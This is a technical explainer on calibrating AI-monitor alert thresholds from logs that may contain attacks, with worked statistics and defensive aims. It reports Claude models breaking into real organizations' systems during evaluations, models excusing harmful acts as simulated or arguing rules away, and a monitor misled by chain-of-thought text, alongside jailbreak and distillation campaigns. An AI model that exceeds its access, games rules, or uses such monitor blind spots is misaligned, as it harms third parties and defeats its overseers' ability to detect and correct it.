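# Setting AI monitor thresholds when the calibration data may already contain attacks

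## Alert thresholds and the data they are set from

An AI monitor scores AI sessions or agent runs for signs of misuse or misaligned action, giving higher scores to more suspicious sessions. When a score passes a set threshold, the monitor raises an alert, usually for a person or a slower model to review. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but can send reviewers more harmless sessions than they can handle. Operators often set the threshold from the scores of many earlier sessions (the baseline). They treat those sessions as harmless and choose a threshold that only a small share of them would have passed. If some of the earlier sessions were attacks, their high scores can raise the threshold enough that later attacks score below it. Factories have set alarm limits from past measurements since the 1920s, and much of the relevant statistics comes from work on their control charts.

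### From session to score to alert

AI companies monitor for users who try to get forbidden help from a model and for agents that may act against their instructions. An agent is a model that works through tools such as a command line or a web browser. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor for each risk. To guard against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a fast classifier passes conversations on those topics to a slower reasoning model, which blocks responses it rates as high-risk. To guard against misaligned actions, a separate system reads the agent's chain of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons), its actions and the conversation. This system runs while the agent works, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It can pause or end the conversation when it detects a potentially severe problem, and business customers can have alerts sent to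 their own security teams. Such checks are now common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 2026 a classifier would review the actions of the company's coding agent by default on most of its paid plans.

*Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on monitoring agents that may secretly pursue a goal of their own, formalizes how an alert threshold is set. Let x be the user's task and T the record of the agent's run, a sequence of tool actions and their outputs. The monitor M takes x and some view T′ of that record and returns a score s = M(x, T′). The designer chooses a target rate α, the share of benign runs that may raise alerts, and uses benign runs to find the threshold q_α that meets it. A run goes to a human supervisor only when s > q_α. The paper defines the best monitor as the one that catches the most malicious runs while keeping alerts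 on benign runs at or below α. Finding q_α this way requires runs that really are benign. A researcher can get them from a labelled test set, but an operator may have only a log that could include attacks.

The score is often just a number that a language model writes at the end of its assessment. The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 means certainty that the agent has done nothing suspicious, 50 means complete uncertainty, and 100 means certainty that the agent has done something unacceptable. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) uses whole numbers from 1 to 10 and records a 5 whenever the monitor fails to return a valid score. In its experiments, the ten-step scale did significantly better than a yes-or-no verdict when false alarms had to be rare. A scale lets the designer adjust the trade-off between false alarms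 and missed attacks by moving the threshold, which a yes-or-no verdict doesn't allow.

### The rate an operator can see

Take a log of 1,000,000 sessions, 1,000 of them attacks, and a monitor with these results:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign sessions | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| Attacks | 819 | 181 | 1,000 |
| All sessions | 1,818 | 998,182 | 1,000,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of benign sessions that raise alerts, here 999 out of 999,000, or 0.1%. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise alerts, here 81.9%. Some papers instead report the false-negative rate, the share of attacks that raise no alert, here 18.1%. The alert rate is the share of all sessions that raise alerts, here 0.182%.

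Only the last of these needs no labels. An operator can count alerts in any log, but to compute the other two rates somebody has to know which sessions were attacks. Write ε for the contamination fraction, the share of the log that consists of attacks. Then

alert rate = false-positive rate + ε × (detection rate − false-positive rate).

For any monitor that does better than chance, the bracket is positive, so the alert rate is higher than the false-positive rate whenever the log contains attacks (ε > 0). If an operator sets the threshold so that 0.1% of a log raises alerts, the false-positive rate is therefore 0.1% only if the log was clean, and lower otherwise.

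A published false-positive rate can actually be the share of all actions blocked, including dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines the false-positive rate as the share of benign actions that the classifier blocks, and reports 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees. The post describes no check that all 10,000 calls were benign. On a separate set of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, the classifier blocked 83%. If one in a thousand of the employees' calls was dangerous and the classifier blocked those at the same rate, about a fifth of the blocks behind the 0.4% would have been correct, and the true false-positive rate would be nearer 0.32%. That error is small in a performance figure, but it matters more when the figure is used to set the threshold.

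### Two ways to draw a limit

In process control, engineers plot a measurement from a production line over time on a control chart, with a centre line at the mean and a limit on either side. When a point falls outside the limits, they look for a cause. The upper limit corresponds to a monitor's alert threshold. The lower limit isn't needed here, because a session that looks unusually innocent doesn't require an alert. The process is in control when its data show only its ordinary variation.

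Schoonhoven and Does (2013), in *A robust Xbar control chart*, describe two phases of control charting. In Phase I, the engineer studies a historical data set, finds the samples that are out of control, and estimates the process mean and standard deviation from the resulting reference sample. In Phase II, the engineer applies the limits to new data as they arrive. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* traces the two names to a 1976 paper by Alt and colleagues, though the ideas are much older. Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues (2014), in *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring*, include in Phase I studying how the process varies, assessing whether it is stable, choosing a model for its in-control state, and estimating its parameters. An operator who just computes a threshold from last quarter's log has done only the last of these steps.

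The classical limit, named after Walter Shewhart, who introduced the control chart, is the baseline mean plus k standard deviations, where k is usually 3. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* gives the chance of a point above that limit as 0.135% for normally distributed data, so a target rate of 0.1% needs a slightly larger k, 3.09.

Another method, the empirical-quantile limit, ranks the baseline scores and sets the threshold just below the lowest score in the top 0.1%. With a million sessions, that is just below the thousandth-highest score. This method doesn't use the mean or standard deviation, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds this way for classifiers that block dangerous requests, setting them so that the classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot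 conversations. The choice between the two kinds of limit predates AI, and practice varies partly by country. According to NIST, American practice accepts a multiple of the standard deviation whether or not the data are normal, while British statisticians generally prefer limits defined by a probability.

The Shewhart limit has one advantage, which is that it uses every session in the baseline, while the quantile depends on the few scores near the top. For a million normally distributed scores, the standard error is about 0.002 standard deviations for the Shewhart limit and about 0.009 for the quantile. Both errors are too small to matter to an operator. In a log of 10,000 sessions, they are ten times as large, and the quantile for a 0.1% target depends on ten sessions. Jiang and Yang (2026) stress in *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle*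 that engineers generally estimate limits from a finite reference sample, and that a chart with estimated limits can perform differently from its design.

Process engineers usually express the false-alarm risk as a waiting time. If each in-control point has probability p of falling outside the limits, independently of the others, the number of points up to the first alarm follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p, called the average run length. A false-positive rate of 0.1% gives an average run length of 1,000 sessions, and the upper 3-standard-deviation limit gives about 741. A production line that yields one point an hour takes about six weeks to produce 1,000 points. At the same false-positive rate, a provider that handles a million sessions a day would get a false alert about every 86 seconds, which may be why papers on AI monitors report rates instead.

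Control limits don't have to be set at three standard deviations. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that someone for whom false alarms are expensive and bad parts are cheap might want a tenth as many alarms, and should widen the limits to match. The lecture also describes the standard model of a fault, in which the mean shifts and parts come from a different distribution from then on. A chart that misses the first bad part therefore has another chance at the next one. Attacks on an AI system can arrive one at a time among thousands of benign sessions, and the monitor may get only one chance to catch each. Where the threshold is set therefore matters more for a monitor than for a chart that watches for a lasting shift.

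### The assumption that the baseline is clean

Both limits depend on the baseline being in control, which for a monitor means that it contains only benign sessions. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but doesn't remove this requirement. If one session in a thousand is an attack, doubling the log leaves that share unchanged. The mean is also vulnerable to attacks in the baseline. An estimate's breakdown point is the largest share of bad data it can absorb without the risk of going arbitrarily far wrong. Park, Kim and Wang (2019) note in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* that this is zero for the mean and one half for the median.

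Statisticians describe a baseline of this kind as a mixture:

F = (1 − ε)F₀ + εF₁

Here F₀ is the distribution of benign scores, F₁ the distribution of attack scores, and F the distribution of all scores in the log. The formula for the alert rate is the same mixture evaluated above the threshold. Schoonhoven and Does use a similar mixture as one of their test cases for control limits. Each measurement has a 95% chance of coming from a standard normal distribution and a 5% chance of coming from a normal distribution with the same spread and a shifted mean. They vary the shift from 0.5 to 9.5 standard deviations.

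In a simulation, the researcher chooses ε and F₁. An operator with an unlabelled log sees only F, and many combinations of ε, F₀ and F₁ produce the same F. For example, a log in which 1,818 sessions score above 3.09 may contain 1,000 attacks, or it may contain none if benign scores have a somewhat heavier upper tail than the operator assumed. The operator cannot tell which without more information about the sessions or the shape of the benign scores.

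### A worked example

Suppose an operator has a log of 1,000,000 sessions and a target rate of 0.1%, so that a clean log would yield 1,000 alerts. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attack scores follow one with mean 4 and the same standard deviation. The log contains 0, 200, 1,000 or 5,000 attacks, so the attack fraction ε is 0, 0.02%, 0.1% or 0.5%. These fractions are far below the 5% in the industrial simulations, but the comparison that matters is with the target rate, and they lie on both sides of it. When ε is 0.1%, the number of attacks equals the number of alerts the operator has planned for.

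The two limits agree closely on the clean log. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the Shewhart limit with k = 3.09 is 3.09, and the thousandth-highest score is within a hundredth or two of that. A threshold of 3.09 is 0.91 standard deviations below the average attack score, so 81.9% of attacks score above it. The counts in the table come from applying this threshold to the log with 1,000 attacks. The monitor is good by most standards, since a random attack scores higher than a random benign session 99.8% of the time, but it misses nearly one attack in five when limited to alerts on one benign session in a thousand.

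Real scores are not normally distributed, and the difference matters most in the upper tail, where the threshold sits. When data are skewed towards high values, the 3-standard-deviation limit is too low and produces too many false alarms. NIST gives the example of counts that follow a Poisson distribution with mean 0.8. Even with no contamination, they exceed the upper limit with probability 0.009, nine times the nominal 0.001. The two limits agree on the clean log because its scores are normal, so that example makes the Shewhart limit look better than a real log would. The empirical quantile handles skew but has trouble with coarse scales. If a monitor scores from 1 to 10 and gives 0.3% of benign sessions a 10, no threshold yields a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the operator can either raise alerts on all the 10s, at three times the target rate, or raise none.

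## What the records behind AI monitors contain

Some companies have published figures that help estimate ε, the share of attacks in a log. These companies report how much live traffic their classifiers refuse, how many alerts their monitors raise, and what they found when they reviewed old transcripts. The records do contain attacks, but their number is harder to establish and depends heavily on what counts as an attack.

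### WildChat and live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds on WildChat, a dataset of real people's conversations that may include real attacks. According to *WildChat* (2024), its creators collected a million conversations, with over 2.5 million turns, by giving free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share their chats. They found a larger share of toxic messages than in five other chat datasets. When the dataset had 650,000 conversations, most of the potentially unsafe use came from people trying to jailbreak the model, or get round its safeguards, with prompts that others had posted online. Those prompts worked on ChatGPT more than 70% of the time. Ai2, the research institute that publishes the dataset, warns that the service's anonymity might encourage conversations that people would avoid on a site that requires registration.

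None of this measures how many WildChat conversations seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is what the classifiers target. A weapons classifier should give a low score to a sexual or hateful message, even though it counts as toxic, and a high score to a politely worded question about a nerve agent, which might be neither toxic nor a jailbreak.

The refusal rate does set an upper bound on ε, the share of WildChat conversations that are weapons requests. If the classifier catches a share d of these requests, the ones it catches make up ε × d of all conversations. This can't exceed the 0.1% that it refuses, so ε is at most 0.1%/d. If d is close to 1, WildChat contains at most about 1,000 such conversations in a million, and at that maximum every refusal would be correct. If d is one half, the maximum is 2,000. Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers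 on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people they had asked to attack the system, and about 1.4% of the attacks got past the best version of one small classifier. That suggests d is high for familiar kinds of attack. For attacks unlike anything in the training data, d could be much lower, which would make the bound looser.

The same researchers report how much live traffic four versions of their system refused, and how often red-teamers found a serious hole in each:

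| System | Live queries refused | Serious holes per 1,000 red-team queries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious exchanges to a better one | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| The final version, with an even cheaper first stage | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

All four rates are below the 0.1% that the researchers allowed on WildChat, but this gap is poor evidence that WildChat is unusually contaminated. WildChat may contain more weapons requests than ordinary traffic does, or more innocent chemistry that resembles them, but there are other possible explanations. In the third system, the better classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat on its own, but in use it reads only the tenth or so of traffic that the first stage passes on, so its refusal rate should be lower.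 The units may also differ. The live rates are shares of queries, while the 0.1% may be a share of conversations, and WildChat has about 2.5 turns per conversation. If each refused conversation has a single refused turn, 0.1% of conversations is about 0.04% of turns, which is roughly what the second and third systems refuse in live use.

A refusal rate on live traffic is an alert rate rather than a false positive rate, because some of the refused users really were asking for help with a weapon. Cunningham and colleagues mostly use the right term, but one chart caption calls the 0.1% on WildChat a "false positive rate", and they describe the final system's lower refusal rate as an improvement in false positives. A refusal rate can also fall because a classifier misses more attacks. That is unlikely here, because red-teaming found fewer vulnerabilities in the later systems. Still, the four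 systems didn't all protect the same model or run at the same time, so part of the change may come from a different mix of users. An earlier generation of the classifiers refused 0.38% of live traffic, about five times as much as the researchers' own version of the same design.

### Attacks that sat in the archive

Anthropic's evaluation records show that real attacks can stay in a log for months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts before July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own files.

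Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company found six runs, out of 141,006 evaluation runs, in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. Claude's instructions were to break into a fictional target, and they stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic counts the six runs as three incidents because Claude attacked the same company in four of them. Two of the three victims had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

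The earliest of these runs dated from April. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman who had questioned Anthropic, complained that the run went undetected for about three months and that nothing suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught it. The first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a batch. In August, while assembling records for the independent evaluator METR, Anthropic found that batch, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

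Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. It found the same four incidents, which spanned seven runs, and no others of similar severity. Anyone who set a threshold that June using the spring's evaluation runs would have counted the known attacks among them as benign.

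The seven runs in 481 million include only break-ins of this severity. Anthropic also looked for milder misbehaviour during training. In about 0.025% of Claude Mythos 5's training episodes, the model acted recklessly, dishonestly or destructively and excused this on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated, which they were. Far more often, a model recognized a rule and then justified breaking it, for instance because the tests wouldn't check. Across five models and three stages of training, a classifier flagged between 1.7% and 4.1% of episodes for this. Anthropic advises caution about absolute rates from a single classifier. Even so, a log that is almost clean for a monitor that looks for break-ins can be badly contaminated for one that looks for broken rules.

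The searches could also have missed break-ins. Anthropic later tested several monitors on the first three incidents. One of its new offline monitors, which reads transcripts after a run has finished, flagged only about 1% of the actions in the worst incident, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that this monitor would probably have missed the incident. The model had repeatedly described the environment as a simulation in its chain of thought, and this misled the monitor. When the researchers removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. It would have caught the other two incidents, though one of them probably only because the model had written about the harm.

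The detection rate of two out of three is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 9% to 99%, because there are so few cases. The sample is also biased because it contains only incidents that an earlier search found.

Everyday internal traffic can get a much less thorough check. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists what the company's offline monitors covered that summer: all of the extended reasoning that came through common agent software, a quarter of the consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic involving tools, and 0.02% of everything else. A second stage filtered out false positives and left about 50 runs a week for researchers to read. If the log in the worked example had the highest contamination considered there, 5,000 attacks in a million sessions, a 0.02% sample would contain 200 sessions and, on average, one attack. There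 would be a 37% chance that it contained none. At the end of August the company announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its agents.

Human reviewers can also mislabel flagged attacks as benign. While checking its training environments for tasks that rewarded cheating, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. The same mistake with a monitor's alert would leave an attack in the baseline, labeled as benign.

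### A company's own tests

Many of the suspicious sessions in a company's log come from tests by its own staff. In March 2026, OpenAI described five months of monitoring the coding agents its employees use. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of runs and that about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts. Many of those came from deliberate internal red-teaming. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

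These figures are also incomplete. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, but employees report only what they notice. The monitor did not cover a little under 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups. For every ten million runs, that could mean nearly 10,000 went unmonitored, about ten times the number of moderate alerts in the entire five months.

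From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers didn't run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. The company later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human turn in the 133 million exchanges from that period. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these and red-teaming exercises for 378, together 95% of the flags. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

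When an operator sets a threshold, red-team sessions count as attacks. Testers write them to look like attacks, so a good monitor will score them that way. A session left in the baseline distorts the threshold just as a real attack with the same score would. The operator should therefore remove these sessions, which is usually much easier than finding real attacks because the company knows who ran its tests.

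The records of who ran red-team attacks may be imperfect, however. In later rounds of Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming programme, participants accessed the model under a separate name, which would make their queries easy to filter out. But some people may have used the programme for other things, and when the researchers counted red-team queries, they included only users with more than 5% of their queries refused. Filtering by model name would then remove some innocent sessions along with the attacks. This does little harm in a large log, but the filter would also miss an attack that an employee tried from an ordinary account.

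The operator can leave the scores from red-team tests out of the threshold calculation and still allow for the tests' alerts when planning the workload. Red-teaming will continue after the operator sets the threshold, and its alerts will take up reviewers' time.

Authorized work that looks like an attack is a harder case, such as a cybersecurity evaluation in which the model is supposed to break into systems. Anthropic doesn't run its cyber classifiers on such evaluations because they would raise too many flags. When it tried them on the transcripts of the three incidents, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns, including many from before the models had reached the public internet. An evaluation that stays inside its sandbox is benign but still gets a high score. These runs belong in the baseline if the monitor will have to score evaluations in future; otherwise they only raise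 the threshold for other traffic. A company that wants to monitor both evaluations and other traffic would do better to keep a separate baseline for each.

### Attacks that come in bulk

Distillation campaigns contaminate a log in another way. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's output. AI companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids competitors to distill Claude. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic later reported a larger campaign, which it linked to Alibaba. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that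 it involved nearly 25,000 accounts and nearly 29 million exchanges.

Anthropic hasn't disclosed its total traffic alongside these counts, so we can't calculate ε from them. Sixteen million exchanges would be 1.6% of a log of a billion, or 0.16% of a log of ten billion. Not every request from the accounts necessarily belonged to a campaign, since one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts also carried unrelated customers' requests.

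How much this traffic affects a threshold depends on the monitor. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A weapons classifier that scores one conversation at a time should give such a prompt a low score, so even a million of them would barely affect the high scores that determine its threshold. The traffic matters more for a monitor that scores whole accounts for repetitive, coordinated use, because these are the accounts it should catch and its baseline may contain thousands of them.

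Bulk attacks also make ε much less predictable. The Alibaba-linked accounts averaged about 1,160 exchanges each, so if each exchange counts as a session, one account could supply more than the 1,000 attacks in the worked example. When attacks arrive independently, a log that contains 1,000 on average will nearly always contain between 900 and 1,100. If the attacks instead come from accounts that produce 1,000 each, and a log contains one such account on average, 37% of logs contain no attacks and 26% contain 2,000 or more. The average ε is the same in both cases, but in the second it is a poor guide to the ε in an operator's single log.

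Attacks and incidents can also be concentrated in one part of the record. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A new model has no history of its own, so its operator may want to set a threshold from the first few days of use, which in this case already included campaign traffic. Anthropic's evaluation incidents were also clustered, though on a much smaller scale. Four of the seven runs came from the same exercise, so a baseline drawn only from that exercise would have had a far higher ε than the whole archive.

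### Plausible values of ε

Converted into shares, the published counts differ by a factor of more than a million:

| Records | Events counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 481 million transcripts (Anthropic) | 7 runs with break-ins | 0.0000015% |
| 133 million contractor exchanges (The Next Web) | 62 flagged transcripts, without the company's own work and red-teaming | 0.00005% |
| The same exchanges | All 1,197 flagged transcripts | 0.0009% |
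| Tens of millions of coding runs (IT Brief UK) | About 1,000 moderate alerts | 0.001% to 0.01% |
| 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs (Anthropic) | 6 runs with break-ins | 0.004% |
| Mythos 5's training episodes (Anthropic) | Harmful acts excused as simulated | 0.025% |
| Live queries to Claude (Cunningham and colleagues) | Refusals | 0.036% to 0.073% |
| Training episodes of five models (Anthropic) | Rules argued away | 1.7% to 4.1% |

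No row in the table is an estimate of ε for a deployed monitor. The break-in counts leave out any break-ins the searches missed. The refusals and alerts include false alarms and leave out missed attacks. The contractor figures divide transcripts by exchanges. A transcript can contain several exchanges, so the share of transcripts is higher than the table shows. The contractors may also behave better than the public, because outside vendors had vetted them at least to some degree.

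For a monitor that looks for weapons requests in public traffic, refusal rates are the most relevant figures. They make the lowest non-zero contamination in the worked example, 0.02%, quite believable. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, contamination would reach that level if two in five refusals were correct, even if the classifier missed nothing. An ε of 0.1% is possible, but the classifier would have to miss at least 27% of attempts, even if every refusal at the highest live rate, 0.073%, were correct. For an ε of 0.5%, it would have to miss at least 85%, which is hard to square with the red-teaming results unless real attackers use quite different methods. Contamination that high is more likely in a log that contains traffic from a bulk campaign, or for a monitor that defines misbehaviour broadly.

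For break-ins and other severe acts by agents, the known cases suggest an ε well below 0.02%. That estimate could be far too low, and better review of the alerts would do little to correct it. Anthropic's staff could read all 62 unexplained contractor transcripts and rule out clear misuse, but nobody can read the other 472 million transcripts in its archive that the first stage of the search didn't flag.

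## How attacks in the baseline move the threshold

If an operator sets the threshold at the top 0.1% of a log of a million sessions, a thousand sessions will score above it, whether they are benign or attacks. If 700 of them are attacks, only 300 are benign, so the threshold is higher than it would be if the operator had used only benign sessions. Later attacks then need higher scores to raise an alert.

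### Bounds on the false-positive rate

Let f be the false-positive rate at the threshold and d the share of the log's attacks that score above it. The operator has placed the threshold so that the log's alert rate is α, and the earlier formula for the alert rate becomes

α = (1 − ε)f + εd

and therefore

f = (α − εd) / (1 − ε).

The operator doesn't know d, but it must lie between 0 and 1. Those extremes give the bounds

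(α − ε) / (1 − ε) ≤ f ≤ α / (1 − ε),

with zero as the lower bound if ε is larger than α. The false-positive rate reaches the lower bound when every attack scores above the threshold, and the upper bound when every attack scores below it.

The false-positive rate can fall much further below its target than it can rise above it. Suppose 0.02% of WildChat's conversations are weapons requests, a believable figure for public traffic. A classifier that refuses 0.1% of WildChat then has a false-positive rate between 0.08% and 0.10002%. The operator could get up to a fifth fewer false alerts than planned, or at most one extra for every 5,000 planned. The main harm from a contaminated log is therefore missed attacks rather than a flood of false alerts.

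The same asymmetry applies to the threshold. *When large n is not enough* (Prendergast and Staudte, 2015), a paper on income statistics, gives the influence function of a quantile, which measures how far the quantile moves when someone adds a tiny amount of data at one value. If a share p of the data lies below the quantile, adding a value above it raises it in proportion to p, and adding a value below lowers it in proportion to 1 − p. At p = 0.999, a value above therefore moves the quantile 999 times as far as a value below. In the worked example, one extra session above the threshold raises it by about 0.0003, while one below lowers it by about 0.0000003. A session that barely passes the threshold raises it as much as one with the highest score in the log.

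### More attacks than planned alerts

When ε is smaller than α, the lower bound on f is positive, so some benign scores always lie above the threshold, and the threshold can't exceed the highest benign score. With 200 attacks in the million sessions, the highest possible threshold is 3.16, regardless of the attacks' scores. When ε exceeds α, attacks alone can fill the top 0.1% of scores, and the threshold then depends on the attacks' scores.

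This makes α the breakdown point of the threshold. Prendergast and Staudte give the breakdown point of a quantile as the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 0.1% for the top 0.1%. If 999 attacks score above everything benign, the thousandth-highest score is the highest benign one, about 4.9 in the worked example. If there is one more such attack, the thousandth-highest score is an attack's. Park and colleagues note that a standard textbook counts the smallest number of bad values that breaks an estimate, here 1,000, instead of the largest number it can tolerate, here 999, but this makes no practical difference in a log this large. The threshold tolerates only one five-hundredth of the contamination that a median does.

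Most monitors score on a fixed scale, so the threshold can rise only to the top of the scale, which no session can exceed, rather than to infinity. On a coarse scale, the threshold can get there before ε reaches α. Suppose a monitor scores from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.05% of benign sessions and to every attack. On a clean log, the operator can alert on every 10 and stay within the 0.1% target. If attacks make up 0.06% of the log, 10s make up about 0.11% of it. An operator who sticks to the target then raises no alerts, and detection falls from 100% to zero.

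Contamination above α also puts a ceiling on detection, even for a monitor that ranks every attack above every benign session. Only a share α of the log can score above the threshold, and attacks are a share ε of the log, so

d ≤ α / ε.

When ε is 0.2%, a 0.1% threshold catches at most half of the attacks in the log, and when ε is 0.5%, it catches at most a fifth. The same limits apply to later attacks if they score like the earlier ones. A better monitor can't raise these limits, because the threshold fixes the number of alerts. This is the same inequality that bounded the number of weapons requests in WildChat, solved for the detection rate instead of ε.

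### The worked example

In the running example, where benign scores average 0 and attack scores 4, the quantile threshold is the value t at which the benign and attack sessions above it add up to 0.1% of the log:

(1 − ε) × P(benign score > t) + ε × P(attack score > t) = 0.001.

Solving this for each number of attacks gives the first three columns of results below. The last two columns are for the Shewhart limit, which is the baseline mean plus 3.09 standard deviations.

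| Attacks in the log | Quantile threshold | False-positive rate | Detection rate | Shewhart limit | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.09 | 0.100% | 81.9% | 3.09 | 81.9% |
| 200 | 3.14 | 0.084% | 80.5% | 3.10 | 81.7% |
| 1,000 | 3.44 | 0.029% | 71.2% | 3.12 | 81.1% |
| 5,000 | 4.84 | 0.00006% | 20.0% | 3.23 | 77.9% |

Two hundred attacks in the baseline barely affect the quantile threshold. A thousand, equal to the number of planned alerts, reduce its detection rate by about eleven percentage points. With 5,000, detection is almost exactly at the 20% ceiling, and the threshold would produce about one false alert per 1.6 million benign sessions.

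The effect of attacks in the log depends on the size of ε relative to α, so it is larger when the target is stricter. At a target of 0.01%, a clean log gives a threshold of 3.72 and a detection rate of 61%. The same 200 attacks that lowered detection by 1.4 points at the looser target raise the threshold to 4.18 and lower detection to 43%.

The effect also depends on how well the monitor recognizes the attacks. If the 5,000 attacks had an average score of 2 instead of 4, the threshold would rise only to 3.29, and detection of such attacks would fall from 14% to 10%. If they averaged 6, a threshold set on clean data would catch 99.8% of them, but the contaminated baseline would raise it to 6.84, which would again catch 20%. That higher threshold would catch only about one in 450 attacks from a group averaging 4. Red-team sessions left in the baseline could therefore hide subtler attacks.

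The operator cannot detect any of this from the number of alerts. If next month's sessions have the same mix as the baseline, 0.1% of them will raise alerts, as planned. With 5,000 attacks per million sessions, nearly all of those alerts will be correct, so reviewers may think the monitor is performing very well. At the clean threshold of 3.09, the monitor would raise about 5,090 alerts per million sessions, a fifth of them false, and catch four times as many attacks. An operator whose reviewers confirm almost every alert should therefore suspect that the threshold is too high.

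Bulk attacks make the outcome harder to predict. In the earlier example of accounts that produce 1,000 attacks each, 37% of logs contain no such account, and a threshold set from them still catches the full 81.9% of attacks. But 26% of logs contain two or more such accounts, and a threshold set from those catches less than half of the attacks.

### Why the Shewhart limit moves less

With 5,000 attacks in the log, the Shewhart limit is still only 3.23. The limit depends on the mean and standard deviation of all one million sessions, and 5,000 attacks at a moderate distance raise the mean by only 0.02 and the standard deviation by about 4%.

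The Shewhart limit is stable only if the attacks don't score too high. Its breakdown point is zero, so a small number of extreme scores can move it arbitrarily far. On a scale from 0 to 100 where benign scores have a standard deviation of two points, an attack near the top can be almost 50 standard deviations above the benign mean. Two hundred attacks at that distance would raise the Shewhart limit to 3.79 standard deviations and cut detection of ordinary attacks to 58%. The quantile threshold would stay at or below 3.16 and still catch 80% of them. The Shewhart limit is therefore the safer choice when the baseline contains many attacks with moderate scores, but not when it contains a few with extreme scores.

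The Shewhart limit also assumes normal scores and is too low when they are skewed. Suppose benign scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Their standard deviation is also 1, so the limit is 4.09, and 1.7% of benign sessions exceed it, 17 times the target. A threshold of 6.91 would meet the target. A few thousand attacks with moderate scores would hardly move the limit, so it would stay too low.

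Whether to interpret an excess of high scores as attacks also depends on the assumption of normality. In the log with 1,000 attacks, 1,818 sessions score above 3.09. The Shewhart limit of 3.12 still flags nearly all of them, which is right if the excess consists of attacks. If the benign scores instead have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, the quantile threshold is right to rise until only 1,000 sessions are above it. Limits based on the median are less affected by extreme scores, but they also require an assumption about the shape of the tail.

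### The conformal version

Conformal inference, a family of methods that turn any model's scores into error guarantees without assuming a distribution, reaches the same result by counting ranks. For a new session with score s and a baseline of n sessions, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of baseline scores ≥ s) / (n + 1).

The added 1 in the numerator counts the new session itself. The operator raises an alert when p ≤ α. With a million baseline sessions and a target of 0.1%, a session triggers an alert when at most 999 baseline scores equal or exceed its own, so the threshold is the thousandth-highest baseline score.

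If the baseline is clean and the new session is benign, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. The chance that it lands in the top 0.1% is then at most 0.1%, for any distribution of scores and any size of baseline. The session must also come from the same distribution as the baseline, independently of it. (A weaker condition, exchangeability, is enough. It requires only that the order of the sessions carry no information.)

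Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, asked what remains of this guarantee when the baseline contains n₀ benign sessions and n₁ outliers, which for a monitor are attacks. Their Lemma 2.2 bounds the false-positive rate:

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) × (1 − α − E[F̂₁(Q)]).

Here Q is the threshold, F̂₁(Q) is the share of the baseline's attacks that score at or below it, and E is the average over possible baselines. Since 1 − E[F̂₁(Q)] is the average share of those attacks that score above the threshold, the bracket equals d − α.

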